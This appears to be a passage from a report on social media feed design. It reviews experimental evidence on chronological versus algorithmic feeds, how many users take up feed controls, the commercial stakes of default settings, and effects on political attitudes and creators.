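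On X, the chronological feed looked better by some measures. News organisations supplied 26.7% of its posts, compared with 11.3% in the algorithmic feed, and political activists supplied 21.5%, compared with 27.3%. Milli and colleagues found more anger and hostility towards political opponents in Twitter's engagement feed than in the chronological one. A chronological feed removes a platform's good ranking decisions along with the bad ones, so its quality depends on whom the user follows and what the ranking had been promoting or hiding.

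A different drawback of random feeds is that they can reduce engagement. In the large experiment in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), randomising the feed led users who tended to share toxic posts to share fewer of them, but also fewer posts overall. The paper suggests adjusting the amount of randomness, so that a platform could trade some engagement for less toxic material.

Another of the 2020 experiments worked more like a filter, removing all reshared posts from some people's Facebook feeds for three months. Iyer's figures imply that they spent about 5% less time on Facebook than the comparison group, and they didn't move to other platforms in significant numbers. They saw less news from untrustworthy sources but also knew less about the news, according to Princeton SPIA, because more of the reshared material came from trustworthy sources than untrustworthy ones. The filter also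 reduced the share of posts from friends by 10 percentage points, which many users wouldn't have expected. Designers should check filters for side effects like these.

### Political attitudes

Switching Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months did not significantly change their polarisation or political knowledge. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said the research added to evidence that the platforms' main features don't by themselves cause harmful polarisation. Jennifer Pan, one of the researchers, said more cautiously that a chronological feed was "no silver bullet".

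The study of X suggests caution about Clegg's interpretation. Switching the algorithm off didn't change people's political attitudes on X either, but switching it on did. People who moved from the chronological to the algorithmic feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Neither switch affected which party people supported or how much they disliked the other one.

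The accounts people follow help to explain the difference. The algorithm led people to follow more conservative activists, whose posts would also appear in the chronological feed. After people new to the algorithm had used it for seven weeks, their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. Turning off recommendations therefore doesn't restore the feed people would have had without them. A platform could help by listing the accounts a user followed after seeing them recommended and offering to unfollow them.

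There are good reasons to be cautious about this result. It depends on about 1,200 people who had chosen the chronological tab before the study and may have differed from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The effect also seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents. Another platform, or X in another year, might promote different material.

A more targeted change can affect people quickly. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), 1,256 people used X for ten days while a browser tool moved posts with anti-democratic or hostile partisan messages up or down in their feeds. These posts were only about a tenth of the feed, but moving them changed how people felt about the opposing party. This is encouraging for controls over tone, since a user who asks for "fewer political arguments" wants something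 similar.

These results are hard to apply to teenagers. The Facebook, Instagram and Twitter studies accepted only adults, and participants in the X study were about 50 years old on average. Short trials with teenagers would also leave a lot unanswered. Trials of quitting social media usually last one to three weeks, according to *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (2026). For a 16-year-old who joined at 14, a three-week trial compares taking a break after two years of use with carrying on as before. It can't show what would have happened if the teenager had never joined, or had used a different feed from the first day.

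### How many people use the controls

Surveys suggest a substantial minority would like a feed without personalisation. *Contesting personalized recommender systems* (2024) reports a survey of 6,217 people in Brazil, Germany, Japan, South Korea, the UK and the US in late 2022. About 19.4% chose a feed in random order, 55.9% chose one of two personalised feeds, and 24.7% didn't know. Germans were the most likely to reject personalisation and Brazilians the least.

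These answers measure intentions, and people often don't do what they say they would in a survey. But random order sounds unattractive, and more people might have chosen a feed of the newest posts from accounts they follow.

In the X study, 24% of participants said they were already using the chronological tab rather than the default. That is high for an optional setting, but X placed the two tabs side by side, and the study admitted only people who used the platform at least several times a month. An option inside a menu would probably attract far fewer people.

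Figures for other controls are much lower or harder to interpret. The For You feed reached about 7% of active Bluesky users in a day, and only a small share of TikTok's users seem to have tried its word filters. The survey about YouTube's "Not interested" button also showed that many people don't know which controls are available.

Even less is known about how many people keep using a control after trying it. The X participants were paid and received two reminders, yet about 15% didn't report sticking to their assigned feed most of the time. A platform could provide much better evidence by publishing how many people open a setting, change it, and still have the change in place a month later.

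### What the default decides

A hypothetical calculation shows why companies care so much about which feed comes first. Suppose people spend 25% less time in the app without recommendations, and the platform earns $100 billion a year from advertising, in proportion to viewing time.

| Default feed | What users do | Total time lost | Income lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations on | 2% switch them off | 0.5% | $0.5 billion |
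| Recommendations on | 24% switch them off, as on X | 6% | $6 billion |
| Recommendations off | 90% leave them off | 22.5% | $22.5 billion |

For the same app and the same two feeds, turning recommendations off by default causes a loss 45 times as large as offering an off switch that 2% of users choose. A company can therefore accept the loss from a very good off switch while fighting hard against a law that makes "off" the default.

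The calculation also shows that uptake is weak evidence of what people prefer. A platform could claim that 98% of users want recommendations if they are on by default, while a regulator could claim that 90% don't if they are off by default. If the 2% who would switch them off and the 10% who would switch them on are different people, the other 88% keep whichever feed they are given. Many of them may have no strong preference, or may never have thought about it.

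A fairer test would be to ask new users to choose, with neither option preselected. Meta's settlement with the US states keeps the personalised feed as the default for teenagers but requires a neutral prompt of this kind. The answers would be useful evidence if Meta published them.

### Creators and discovery

Recommendations help people find things they didn't know to look for, which matters most to new users who follow few accounts. They also help creators reach people who don't follow them. A recommender system could show a good video by a gardener with 50 followers to thousands of people who like gardening. In a chronological feed, the video can't reach a large audience unless followers share it.

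X's algorithm mostly showed people posts that were already popular. The median post had 933 likes in the algorithmic feed, compared with 40 in the chronological feed. Some of that gap exists because newer posts have had less time to collect likes and the algorithm's promotion brings in more. But the gap is large enough to suggest that small accounts have a better chance of being seen by their existing followers in a chronological feed.

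A chronological feed would help small creators whose loyal followers rarely see their posts, but it would probably hurt those just starting out. News organisations would gain a lot on X, where their share of posts was more than twice as high in the chronological feed. Entertainment accounts would lose, since their share fell from 51.6% to 42.4%.

A good topic control could suit small creators better than either the engagement-driven feed or a feed with recommendations switched off. If a user asks for gardening, the platform can search for gardening videos from accounts of any size and reserve some places for new accounts. But if it picks the most engaging gardening videos, the same few popular gardeners are likely to fill the feed.

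### Narrower feeds and extra work

People who choose their own content may choose less of what they disagree with. The feed that Milli and colleagues built from stated preferences contained less hostility, but almost entirely because it had fewer posts from the reader's political opponents and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A reader could find this feed calmer while learning less about what their opponents think.

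The small pool of posts may have made this worse, because it might have contained few civil posts from the other side. Milli and colleagues also tried putting the less hostile posts first when several had the same preference score, instead of ordering them randomly. This greatly reduced hostility without increasing the share of posts from the reader's own side.

It isn't clear how much harm a narrower feed does. Another 2020 Facebook experiment cut content from politically like-minded sources by about a third and found no measurable effect on eight political attitudes. That trial made feeds less one-sided, so it can't rule out harm from making them more so, but it suggests the effects over a few months may be small.

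People also differ in what they want to see. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues note that some users want to avoid misinformation completely, while others want to know what their relatives are seeing so they can talk to them about it. A single default can't suit both groups, which is one of the better arguments for user control, even if control makes some feeds narrower.

Controlling a feed takes extra work. Participants in small usability studies liked having control but often found it demanding. People with more time, confidence or education may benefit most. On X, 63% of people using the chronological tab had a college education, compared with 56% of those on the default. This lends some support to critics who argue that platforms should improve the default for everyone instead of leaving the choice to individuals. Platforms can do both, but a better default would help users who never open the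 settings more than extra controls would.

### Controls that raise engagement

User control doesn't have to hurt the platform in the long run. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which collects lessons from industry, describes a YouTube test that ranked trashy and sensational videos lower. Viewing was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in a comparison group. If YouTube had judged the change after three weeks, it might have abandoned an improvement that later increased viewing.

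The same paper reports that the effect of a ranking change on the number of daily users can take about a month to reach half its final size. If the effect grows at a steadily slowing rate, a two-week test would show only about 30% of it. A platform that tests a new topic control for two weeks could easily see the lost viewing time but miss most of the benefit from people who keep coming back.

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Milli et al., 2024) reports that 18 experts at a workshop, including people from seven major platforms, agreed that using survey answers in ranking can improve retention, meaning that more people keep using the service. The obstacles include a shortage of good data and difficult trade-offs. Milli and colleagues also cite an experiment on Twitter in which ranking hostile political posts lower didn't reduce how much people liked and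 shared.

These results come from changes that platforms or researchers made for everyone in a test group, so they don't prove that people would use a control well enough to get the same benefit. The changes to the ranked feed were also fairly small, so the results give little reason to expect that time spent on the platform would eventually recover after falling under a full chronological feed.

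A control that raises engagement isn't necessarily good for users either. Typing "more gardening" gives the platform valuable information about a person's interests, and the resulting videos could be as hard to stop watching as the old ones. In the crisps-and-salad model, a longer visit might mean that the user has found more worthwhile posts or is having more trouble leaving. To find out which, a platform could ask a sample of users a day later whether they were glad they had spent the time.
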